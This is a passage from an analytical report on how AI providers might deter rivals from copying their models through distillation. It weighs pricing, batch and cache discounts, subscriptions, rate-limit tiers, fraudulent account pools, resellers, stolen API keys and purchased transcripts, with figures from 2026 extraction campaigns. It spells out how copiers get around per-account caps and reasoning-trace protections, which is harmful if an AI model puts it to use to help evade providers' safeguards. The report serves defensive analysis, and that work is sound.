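Raising the price would also lose sales to honest customers. Suppose a model earns $100 million a year and costs $40 million to run, and that doubling the price would drive away 70 percent of usage. Revenue would fall to $60 million and running costs to $12 million, cutting profit from $60 million to $48 million. The increase would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $12 million a year in losses from copying. Many customers are already struggling with their bills. Axios reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their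 2026 AI token budgets by May.

Finally, the copier can switch providers. In the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable on a test of business workflows, 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent. A copier that wanted that ability could send its requests to Google if Fable's price rose. The copier's cost therefore depends on the price of the cheapest adequate teacher model, which one provider can't raise alone.

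These are strong reasons to doubt that a general price increase would deter large copiers, but they are weaker when only one provider has a new ability.

### What the newest models can still charge for

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, and that GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8 percent. With a lead that large, a copier has no close substitute to copy, and the provider can charge a premium. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as GPT-6 Sol.

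The premium is too small to change most copiers' decisions, though. The long piece of reasoning priced earlier costs 42 cents on Fable 5.2 and 26 cents on the Opus models that Alibaba's operators queried. At the higher price, all 151 million exchanges in that campaign would cost about $63 million instead of $39 million. That is 1.6 times as much, but the break-even price in most of the earlier estimates was at least 2.6 times the list price.

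Copiers' need for speed also helps the provider. A copier who waits for cheaper access gets an ability that competitors may already offer, so a rival laboratory that needs to keep up has to pay close to the launch price. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours suggests that copiers want the latest one. But the copy is also worth more to a rival in a hurry. The need for speed probably strengthens caps as a deterrent more than it strengthens prices, since a cap delays even a copier who can afford any price.

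A provider could also charge separately for reasoning traces. Most customers want only the answer, but copiers often want the reasoning too, so they would pay most of the charge. At an extra $200 per million tokens, a 10,000-token trace would cost $2 more, and 151 million traces would add about $302 million. That would make Alibaba's campaign unprofitable under the lower estimate for the work it replaced, $45 million, but not under the higher estimate of $450 million.

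A copier could avoid a separate charge for traces with a prompt like the one Alibaba's operators used, so charging for traces or withholding them works only if the provider can also block such prompts. Withholding traces also protects some abilities better than others, since traces helped the student in *The Distillation Game* far more with arithmetic than with competition problems.

### Discounts that suit a copier

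Providers offer discounts for work that is repetitive, high-volume and not urgent, and extraction is often all three. The table shows terms from the two companies' price pages in autumn 2026.

| Discount | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing, for customers who can wait | 50 percent off input and output | 50 percent off |
| Reading repeated input from a cache | 90 percent off for most models, 95 percent for Opus 5.5, 97.5 percent for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 90 percent off |

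Batch processing suits a copier with a long list of unrelated questions, because the answers can arrive in any order. It halves the price, so the long piece of reasoning costs 21 cents on Fable 5.2, less than the 26 cents it costs on the older Opus models without the discount. Batching is less useful for agent sessions, in which each request depends on the previous reply.

Caching helps most with those sessions. The table shows the price of the agent step from the earlier example, in which 95 percent of the input comes from the cache.

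| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.5 cents | 11.4 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 85.6 cents | 12.5 cents |

Fable 5.2's list price is 60 percent higher than the older model's, but the agent step costs only about 10 percent more because its cached input is so cheap, assuming Anthropic's usual 25 percent surcharge for writing to the cache. A provider that looked only at the list price would greatly overestimate how much the newer model costs to copy.

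Customers can combine the two discounts. On Anthropic's rate card for Fable 5.1, cached input in a batch costs $0.125 per million tokens, one-eightieth of the $10 list price. This would help a copier who attaches the same long instructions to every question. The saving doesn't apply to output, which accounts for most of the cost of a reasoning trace.

Free credits matter mainly for small extractions. Anthropic gives new API users a small amount of credit. If the credit were $5, a hundred accounts would provide $500, about what Taori and colleagues spent on the 52,000 examples for Alpaca. Five thousand accounts would provide $25,000, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $39 million campaign. Anthropic may negotiate lower prices for high-volume users, academics and researchers, so someone extracting a model on a large scale could ask for a discount with a convincing cover story.

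A provider can restrict these offers without raising its list prices. For example, reserving batch processing for customers with an established record would double the price of a batched extraction from new accounts. New customers with legitimate bulk work would also pay more, but only until they qualified.

### Subscriptions worth more than their fee

A flat-rate subscription can be a larger subsidy than any of these discounts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200, both including Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had the same API price as the Opus models in Alibaba's campaign, so the long piece of reasoning again cost 26 cents. The table shows how much a $200 subscriber would receive at that price if the plan's limits allowed each level of use.

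| Long exchanges per day | Monthly value at list price | Effective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | about $200 | none |
| 100 | $780 | 74 percent |
| 500 | $3,900 | 95 percent |

At 500 exchanges a day each, about 3,400 subscriptions could collect 151 million exchanges in three months for about $2 million, compared with $39 million at API prices. Doubling the API price wouldn't change the subscription fees. The copier is limited by how much use each plan allows, so a provider should calculate the most that a subscriber can extract in a month and what it would cost at the API's list price.

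Plans like these make sense when most subscribers use much less than they could. Axios notes that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, whereas a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. In May 2026, Anthropic began metering subscribers' use of Claude through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw and charged it to a separate monthly credit. Axios links the change to agents' heavy use and Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity, but the change also reduces the subsidy to anyone who collects data through such tools to copy the model.

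The change was unpopular. Some customers said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex for free. Competition holds down API prices, and it also means a company can lose customers if it alone tightens its subscriptions.

Flat-rate plans still include the newest models. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. According to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT, with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. A message cap does little to limit extraction unless it also accounts for length, because a copier can put several questions in each message and ask for long answers. Metering tokens removes that advantage and makes it easier to compare subscription and API prices.

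## Setting rate limits and usage tiers

The monthly spending cap restricts someone trying to copy a model more than any other limit that AI providers publish. The limits on requests and tokens per minute are so high that an account running at full speed would reach its monthly cap in a few days at most, and sometimes in minutes.

### What providers count

Providers usually apply several limits to an account at once and refuse further requests when the account reaches any of them. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI limits requests and tokens separately, and it counts failed requests, so a program that keeps retrying uses up its allowance. Google limits requests and input tokens per minute and also sets a daily request quota, which resets at midnight Pacific time.

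Some limits cover longer periods. Since May 17, 2026, subscribers to Google's Gemini apps have had an allowance that refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly limit. Long chats and complex prompts use more of it. API customers of all three companies have a monthly cap in dollars.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its per-minute limits with the token-bucket algorithm. The "tokens" here are permits to send a request, not units of text. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of permits and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one permit, and the provider refuses requests that arrive when the bucket is empty.

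Suppose the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one per second, which corresponds to a limit of 60 requests a minute.

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 30 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 75 seconds | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 300 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Between 75 and 300 seconds the bucket is full, so the customer gains nothing by waiting longer. If the bucket holds C permits and gains r per minute, the most requests it can accept in t minutes is

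**C + r·t**

Here that is 120 in the first minute, 3,660 in the first hour and 2,592,060 in 30 days. The bucket's size determines how large a burst can be, and the refill rate determines the long-run average.

Limiting bursts does little to slow someone copying a model, because only the average request rate matters to them. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, which is like having a bucket that holds a single permit. Customers with uneven traffic would notice the difference, but over 30 days a copier could send only 59 fewer requests than with a bucket that holds 60 permits.

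OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. It advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours, which hardly matters to someone collecting data for weeks.

### The published tiers

All three companies revised their tiers in 2026. Anthropic raised its rate limits and reduced its tiers to three on June 26, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI went from five paid tiers to three on October 6, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google sped up promotion between tiers in March and added limits on spending per ten minutes in June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

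The table shows the terms in autumn 2026. The per-minute limits are for GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 at Anthropic.

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a supported country | $100 | – | – |
| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 of credit in total | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
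| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 of credit in total | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output |
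| Google Tier 1 | Link a billing account | $250 | – | – |
| Google Tier 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days from first payment | $2,000 | – | – |
| Google Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days from first payment | $20,000 to more than $100,000 | – | – |

Google shows customers their request and token limits in its AI Studio console. It also limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10, $50 and $200 for the three paid tiers. At those rates a Tier 1 account could reach its monthly cap in a little over four hours, and a Tier 3 account with a $100,000 cap could reach it in three and a half days.

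Moving up a usage tier at OpenAI costs a copier nothing extra, because the $500 buys credit that the copier can spend on queries. Getting started is also cheap at Google, which cut its minimum credit purchase from $10 to $5 on September 3, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes.

Anthropic makes higher tiers harder to buy. According to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase moves an account up, except that an organization gets at least the Build tier if it links its API account to a Team subscription to claim monthly credits. Customers can also request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. New organizations may start in an Evaluation tier, which is below the Start tier and has limits that Anthropic doesn't publish.

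Google also sells its Gemini models to enterprises through a separate service on Google Cloud, which sets each customer's baseline usage rate according to what the customer spent over the past 30 days. Customers may exceed their baseline whenever there is spare capacity. For the Pro models, the baseline ranges from 500,000 to 2 million tokens a minute. The fixed ceiling is 30,000 requests a minute for each model in each region, or 43.2 million a day.

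### The reasons providers give

The companies explain their limits mainly in terms of capacity, fairness and abuse. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the service to overload or disrupt it. Anthropic wants to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", share resources fairly and protect customers from accidental overspending. It says the low starting limits for new accounts are part of its effort to prevent fraud. Google gives similar reasons and says its limits on spending per ten minutes protect customers from unexpected charges.

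None of the three rate-limit guides mentions extraction or distillation, though "misuse" could include them. Where Anthropic does name extraction, it acts on what a request asks for. Since June 9, 2026, its API has had a refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests it blocks under its terms against reverse engineering and duplicating its models. The tighter usage limits that 许 described are closer to a rate limit aimed at copying, but they apply only to accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

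The companies chose the numbers in their published tiers for purposes other than preventing copying, so it would be unfair to judge the tiers as a failed defense against it. Some of their recent changes made copying easier. Anthropic raised its limits while Alibaba's campaign was under way. In March 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced that Google was lowering the spending required for its higher tiers so that customers could get more capacity sooner.

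### How many accounts, for how long

Suppose a copier wants ten million exchanges and the provider allows each account 1,000 a day. One account would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years. To finish in 30 days, the copier needs

**A = n / (q·T) = 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 30) = 333.3**

which means 334 accounts.

The first step with the published limits is to find which one the copier reaches first. The long piece of reasoning priced earlier, with 10,000 output tokens, costs 21 cents at Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An account in Anthropic's Start tier can receive 400,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 40 of these exchanges. At that rate it could collect 1.7 million exchanges in 30 days, but it would reach its $500 cap in an hour, after only about 2,400.

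An account in the Scale tier could collect 200 a minute, or 8.6 million in 30 days. Its $200,000 cap covers about 960,000, which the account could collect in just over three days. At both ends of the range, the dollar cap limits the total.

The next table shows how many accounts a copier would need to finish within one calendar month if every exchange were this long. The counts come from the earlier cases, though most of those copiers used other models and some took longer than a month.

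| Extraction | Exchanges | Bill | Start accounts | Scale accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues' questions to Gemini | 59,029 | $12,300 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | $31,200 | 63 | 1 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | $83,200 | 167 | 1 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | $707,000 | 1,415 | 4 |
| The ten-million example | 10 million | $2.1 million | 4,160 | 11 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $2.7 million | 5,408 | 14 |

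One Scale account would be enough for each of the three smaller extractions. It could also generate 4.3 billion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's training set, in a day and a half for $86,000.

Shorter exchanges need fewer accounts. The short reply priced earlier costs 1.6 cents on Opus 5.5, so a single Scale account could buy all ten million replies for $160,000. Buying them through Start accounts would take 320 accounts, almost as many as the cap of 1,000 a day would require.

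The result is similar for OpenAI's top tier, which has a $200,000 cap. A long reasoning exchange on GPT-6 Astra costs 52 cents, so the cap pays for about 385,000 of them. That is more than twice as many exchanges as in DeepSeek's February campaign and slightly fewer than in Xiaomi's. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much, so the same cap pays for 1.9 million exchanges.

These figures assume that the account has already reached the top tier and that nobody at the company questions its traffic. But batch discounts would double the number of exchanges each cap allows. The reset date also helps someone copying a model, because Anthropic restores access at the start of each calendar month. A Scale account that began three or four days before the end of a month could spend $400,000 in about a week. A cap on spending over the previous 30 days would prevent this.

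### Requests, tokens or dollars

Limits on requests are simple to explain and protect servers from floods of traffic, but like message caps on subscriptions, they don't limit how many questions a customer puts in each request. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, a copier who put 20 short questions in each request could collect ten million answers in 30 days with 17 accounts instead of 334. OpenAI recommends combining tasks this way to customers who run short of requests but have tokens to spare.

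Token limits remove most of that advantage and follow the provider's computing costs more closely. A provider worried about extraction should limit input and output separately, because the output is what a student model learns to imitate. Anthropic already does this, and its input limits for Claude exclude text read from a cache. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80 percent come from the cache. This is a sensible concession to agent users. A tight output limit would still inconvenience honest customers who need long documents or a lot of reasoning.

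A dollar cap limits input and output together, weighted by price, across all of a provider's models. Per-minute limits often apply to each model separately, so without such a cap a copier can get around them by using several models. At Anthropic, for instance, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and the Opus 4 models have three separate allowances, and a copier willing to learn from any of them can use all three.

A dollar cap allows more usage whenever prices fall. Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less per token than Opus 5, so the same $500 pays for 25 percent more exchanges. A provider that uses dollar caps to slow extraction should work out how many output tokens each cap allows and reset the cap after every price cut.

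### Short windows and long ones

A rate limit with a short window can block an honest customer while letting a copier through. Suppose an accounting firm sends 50,000 requests on the last day of each month and none on other days, while a copier sends 5,000 every day. A daily cap of 10,000 blocks most of the firm's requests but lets the copier collect 150,000 responses in 30 days. A monthly cap of 60,000 allows all of the firm's requests and cuts the copier's total by 60 percent.

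Rate limits over short windows are still necessary because a monthly cap doesn't prevent a brief overload. They also reduce the damage a stolen key or faulty program can do before anyone notices.

A disadvantage of long windows is that a customer who reaches the cap may be cut off for weeks. At Anthropic, API access stops until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit, and any product built on that access stops working. A provider that relies on monthly caps needs staff who can review requests for increases quickly. Combining a short window with a long one, as Google does in its Gemini apps, makes sense if the short-window limit is based on server capacity and the long-window limit on how much data the provider is willing to let one customer collect.

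### How quickly to promote an account

*How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists an earlier scheme with five paid tiers. The top tier required $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment, and it allowed $10,000 of use a month. The current top tier requires half as much in payments, has no listed waiting period and allows 20 times as much monthly use.

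The case for fast promotion to higher tiers is that a new business may have real demand from its first week and may go to a competitor if it has to wait a month for capacity. Payments are also reasonable evidence that a customer can cover its bills, which matters to a provider worried about unpaid debts.

When promotion is slow, a ban sets a copier back further, because the replacement account starts at the bottom tier. Under Google's rules, a banned Tier 3 account takes at least 30 days to replace. At OpenAI, the copier could apparently buy $500 of credit on a new account and continue. A month's delay matters most just after a new model comes out, when copying is most attractive. But copiers can open accounts early and let them age, so the waiting period mainly slows those who didn't prepare or who lose accounts faster than they can replace them.

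Anthropic promotes customers to higher tiers based on their usage history but doesn't publish the thresholds. This makes it harder for someone trying to copy a model to plan, but honest customers can't plan around the thresholds either.

A provider can also restrict its newest models more tightly at every tier. Anthropic allows Start accounts 100,000 output tokens a minute on its Fable 5 models, a quarter of the allowance for Opus 5.5. The lower limit may just reflect how much computing the larger model needs. To slow extraction, the provider would also have to give the new model its own monthly cap, because an account can spend $500 in less than two hours even at the lower rate.

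### Whose usage to add up

How well a limit works depends on how the provider defines a customer. All three companies apply limits above the level of the individual API key, which a customer can create in seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic set limits for a whole organization. Google applies its rate limits to each project, but Stephen and Babar explain that the monthly cap covers everything under one billing account, so splitting work among several projects doesn't raise the cap.

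Limiting usage by payment method is stricter than limiting it by account. Suppose the 334 accounts in the first example share ten payment cards. With a cap of 1,000 exchanges a day on each card, the copier could collect only 10,000 a day and would need 1,000 days instead of 30 to collect ten million. Anthropic found that accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, which suggests that such a rule would catch some copiers. It would also restrict a large company that pays for 20 independent departments with one card, so the provider would need a way to grant exceptions.

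A cap per verified organization is stricter still. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to submit its legal name, address and other official details before it can use certain models or features. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that when OpenAI introduced identity checks in April 2025, one government-issued ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Under that rule, verifying 334 organizations within 90 days would take 334 people's documents, and the price of an account would become whatever one person's documents cost. OpenAI used verification to control access to models, but a provider could also use it to decide who gets a high monthly cap.

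When a platform serves many customers through one account, a cap on that account restricts all of them even if only one is copying the model, so these platforms need controls on individual customers. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or authorized reseller identify the end customer behind each request so that Anthropic can restrict that customer alone. OpenAI advises developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limits for each user, with a hard stop or manual review for anyone who exceeds them. Both measures depend on the platform's cooperation, so they won't help against a platform that exists to resell access in breach of the provider's terms.

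### Limits low enough to stop a copier

A low cap on every account would hurt the provider's largest customers first, because some of them send more requests than the copiers do. In *Maximum requests per minute*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer planning a new product expected up to 5,184,000 calls a day. At that rate, the customer would pass ten million calls in less than two days. A provider would have to cap an account at about 27,400 exchanges a day to make ten million take a year, and that is roughly half a percent of what this customer might need.

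Ordinary software teams can reach similar volumes. If 50 developers each run a coding agent that makes 3,000 requests a day, they will send 3.3 million requests in a month with 22 working days, close to the 3.4 million in Moonshot's February campaign.

The provider can instead keep the cap low only for accounts that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic already has a Custom tier with no monthly cap, for customers whose limits it sets individually. If it reduced the highest automatic cap from $200,000 to $20,000, customers who spend more than $20,000 a month would have to explain their needs to an account manager, and most could presumably do so. At the prices used above, the ten-million extraction would require 104 unreviewed accounts instead of 11, and Xiaomi's would require five instead of one.

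## How many accounts and resellers defeat per-account limits

Lowering a per-account cap so that an extraction takes 104 accounts instead of 11 stops only a copier who can't get another 93. Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for accounts that look independent but serve one operator. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server. Such networks often give the same job to several computers as a precaution, but this achieves nothing if one person secretly runs all of them. *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a large network has no practical way to stop one person from posing as many.

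Two of the paper's results also apply to API accounts. Suppose a network admits anyone who passes a test that a basic computer can just manage, such as a long calculation. An attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass it 100 times and get 100 identities, even if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and get an unlimited number of identities.

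A model provider is better placed because, as a central authority, it can ask for a phone number, a payment card or a passport. But if it checks only at sign-up, an applicant can borrow what the check requires and return it afterwards. A per-account cap does little when accounts are cheap, so the provider has to know the price of an additional account (a in the deterrence condition).

### What one more account costs

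For the 2014 study *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven sellers. Prices ranged from 8.5 to 50 cents per account, and phone verification made an account 10 to 100 times as expensive as an unverified one. Google disabled 68 percent of the purchased accounts within a month, so each surviving account effectively cost between 27 cents and $1.56.

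The study also shows that sellers get around phone checks by using numbers briefly and reusing them. Abusers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users, and fewer than 30 percent of the numbers were unique. This is a practical example of Douceur's second result. Asking for the number again a few weeks later would force a seller to keep it.

The black-market price of Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent while sellers were exploiting free internet phone numbers. It returned to its earlier level after Google restricted those numbers and some mobile carriers. When Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts, only 12 percent used numbers from the phone company that had previously supplied 80 percent, and some sellers had moved to services the researchers hadn't seen before. The researchers recommend watching the black-market price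 for early warning that a defense is failing, and an AI provider could do the same for its own accounts.

Phone checks are still cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one text-message verification over the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
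| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. A provider that accepts numbers from any country gets little benefit from those rules, because a buyer can choose the cheapest country. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. If a buyer had to pay for failures too, a 26-cent verification with a 21 percent success rate would cost $1.24 per working account.

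Accounts that come with access to computing cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a shop advertising accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, for $30, $45 and $70. These prices matter here because resellers also reach Claude through outside cloud platforms. Twitter accounts cost much less, typically four cents each in 2012 and 2013, according to an article from the RCMP, Canada's national police.

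None of these prices is for an account with an AI provider, which may also require a working payment card. They suggest a range from a few cents to about $70, which is too wide for setting a cap, so a provider would have to check what its own accounts sell for. It should also subtract the value of anything it gives to new accounts. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that sellers register accounts in bulk to collect $5 of free credit from each. If opening such an account costs 26 cents, the seller is $4.74 ahead before paying for any queries.

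### The accounts behind the 2026 campaigns

In February, Anthropic reported that three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. Later disclosures include enough detail to calculate daily averages. The second Alibaba row comes from a letter to American lawmakers that Uren describes, and the other rows come from Anthropic's September report.

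| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, in June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | under 6 |

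The Zhipu average is correct only if all 770,609 exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which is the likely but not certain reading of the report. Anthropic also attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period. If those exchanges went through the same accounts, the average would be about 1,100 per account per day.

Even the highest of these averages is far below the published limits. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so an account could send 860 requests in 13 seconds. A cap of 1,000 a day wouldn't have affected Alibaba's average account. A cap low enough to halve that account's traffic would also have stopped an honest developer whose coding agent makes 3,000 requests a day. Moonshot's average account sent fewer requests than many people type into a chatbot, so no workable throttle would have slowed it.

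A lower cap would still have forced the operators to find more accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. At 26 cents each, the extra 26,500 would have cost about $6,900, which is trivial next to a campaign worth millions of dollars at list price. At $70 each, they would have cost about $1.9 million.

Averages can also mislead because an operator may rotate its accounts. The two Alibaba rows differ 33-fold because daily traffic at the peak was nearly five times the earlier average and was divided among a seventh as many accounts. The 25,000 accounts probably include many that were active for only a few days. If only 27 of Zhipu's 273 accounts were active on any given day, each active account sent about 2,850 exchanges a day, ten times the average in the table.

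Capping the total a new account can collect works better against rotation than a daily cap, which gives every new account a fresh allowance. If each account had been limited to 500 exchanges in its first month, Zhipu's operators would have needed 1,542 accounts instead of 273, regardless of how they rotated them. Legitimate new users with heavy workloads would hit the same limit, so the provider would need a quick way to raise it for them.

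All these counts come from the company that was copied. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in the February case from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies confirmed the identification in some cases. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Tian Feng replied in the *Global Times* that distillation is common across the industry, which is true but irrelevant to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

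### The reseller trade

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, which leaves a large market for resellers. Qian describes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who buy access through "transfer stations". These are servers outside the country that forward a customer's request through an account the operator controls and pass back the reply. Price also draws customers to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper on unofficial APIs, notes that providers set their prices for businesses, which can make the leading models too expensive for students and individual researchers.

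*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. An occupant of one Beijing office building, quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants are in the business.

Each transfer station relies on a chain of suppliers. Some merchants sell accounts in bulk, others sell phone verifications or payment cards, and pool operators combine hundreds of accounts into one service. Customers include individuals, businesses and smaller resellers. Qian found that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so the suppliers and customers remain when a provider shuts down one operator. A replacement can open within hours.

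Resellers usually charge one yuan, about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, according to Qian, and some charge less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists ten services with median discounts of 94 to 98 percent and mentions a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, about $60.

Part of the resellers' discount comes from providers' free credits and flat-rate subscriptions. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the trade's profits, describes operators who split each subscription among 20 customers and earn margins above 50 percent. It adds that a price war has since cut those profits and driven out small operators. This competition also keeps access cheap for people trying to copy a model.

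Another part of the discount may come from resellers substituting weaker models. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers that found many were doing this. A service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with about 84 percent for Google's own API. Anyone who trained on such answers would be copying the wrong model. A large laboratory can test what it buys, but testing uses up queries, and a sample may miss a reseller that substitutes only some of the time.

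Resellers also use the same account for customers with different purposes. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also reported that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A limit on one of these accounts restricts only part of several customers' traffic, and the network can send the rest through another account.

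Bans have had little lasting effect on such networks. Alibaba, for example, switched to a second pool of accounts. The same report by Anthropic describes a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. After a ban in May 2026, its operator returned within days and was using subscriptions registered under new identities within weeks.

### When someone else pays

The deterrence condition assumes that the attacker pays the provider's price, p, for each query. If the attacker uses a stolen payment card, the cardholder, the bank or the provider bears the cost, and if the attacker uses a stolen API key, the key's owner does. Either way, p is zero for the attacker, so doubling the provider's price would only double the loss to whoever pays the bill.

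The attacker still has to obtain the card or key, so its price becomes part of *a*. A stolen key may provide far more usage for that price than a new account, because it belongs to an organization that has already passed the provider's checks and may have reached a high tier. In a case of data theft unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that the intruders used one stolen key for about three weeks. A key from an organization with a $200,000 monthly cap would buy about 770,000 long pieces of reasoning on Opus 4.7.

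Caps work better than prices against stolen keys, because a thief can't exceed the key's limit. An organization that normally spends $3,000 a month could ask for a cap of $5,000, which would reduce those 770,000 exchanges to at most about 19,000. Providers could encourage lower caps by making them easy to raise when a customer needs more.

Qian considers it difficult to verify how much of the trade runs on stolen credentials, and much of the supply could come from legitimate discounts that resellers exploit. If most resellers pay something, a higher list price would still raise their costs, though by less than it would raise an honest customer's.

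### Transcripts that need no queries

A copier can also buy records of past exchanges. A reseller handles every request and reply, so it can save them and sell the record. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from outside vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications or routing services. The buyer needs no accounts (n is zero), so no rate limit or ban applies to it.

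Programmers' transcripts are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, long chains of steps and often some sign of whether the answer worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offered cheap access only to attract customers and made their profit from the logs. In May, Qian said the claim that resellers systematically sell their logs was unverified. Anthropic's September finding about SenseTime supports the claim in one case but doesn't show how common the practice is.

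A reseller could charge customers less than it pays for access if it also sells the transcripts. Suppose an exchange costs the reseller 8 cents, the customer pays 5 cents, and four laboratories each pay 1 cent for the transcript. The reseller takes in 9 cents and makes a profit of 1 cent. Each laboratory pays 1 cent for an exchange that may have cost 26 cents at list price, and the provider receives only one payment for data that four rivals use to train their models.

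Purchased transcripts have drawbacks as training data. The buyer gets whatever questions customers asked, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment with Gemini showed how much a student model gains from well-chosen ones. The answers may also come from a different model than the one advertised. Since the reseller saves only what the provider sends, the provider can make every transcript less useful by revealing less. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude now summarizes its reasoning.

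MiniMax went further and ran its own reseller, according to Anthropic, through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection. The reseller sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training, which would mean the customers were paying for MiniMax's training data. The choice of American models is weak evidence on its own, since a reseller's customers can't easily buy them elsewhere. The hidden ownership and the absence of MiniMax's own models are harder to explain as ordinary business.

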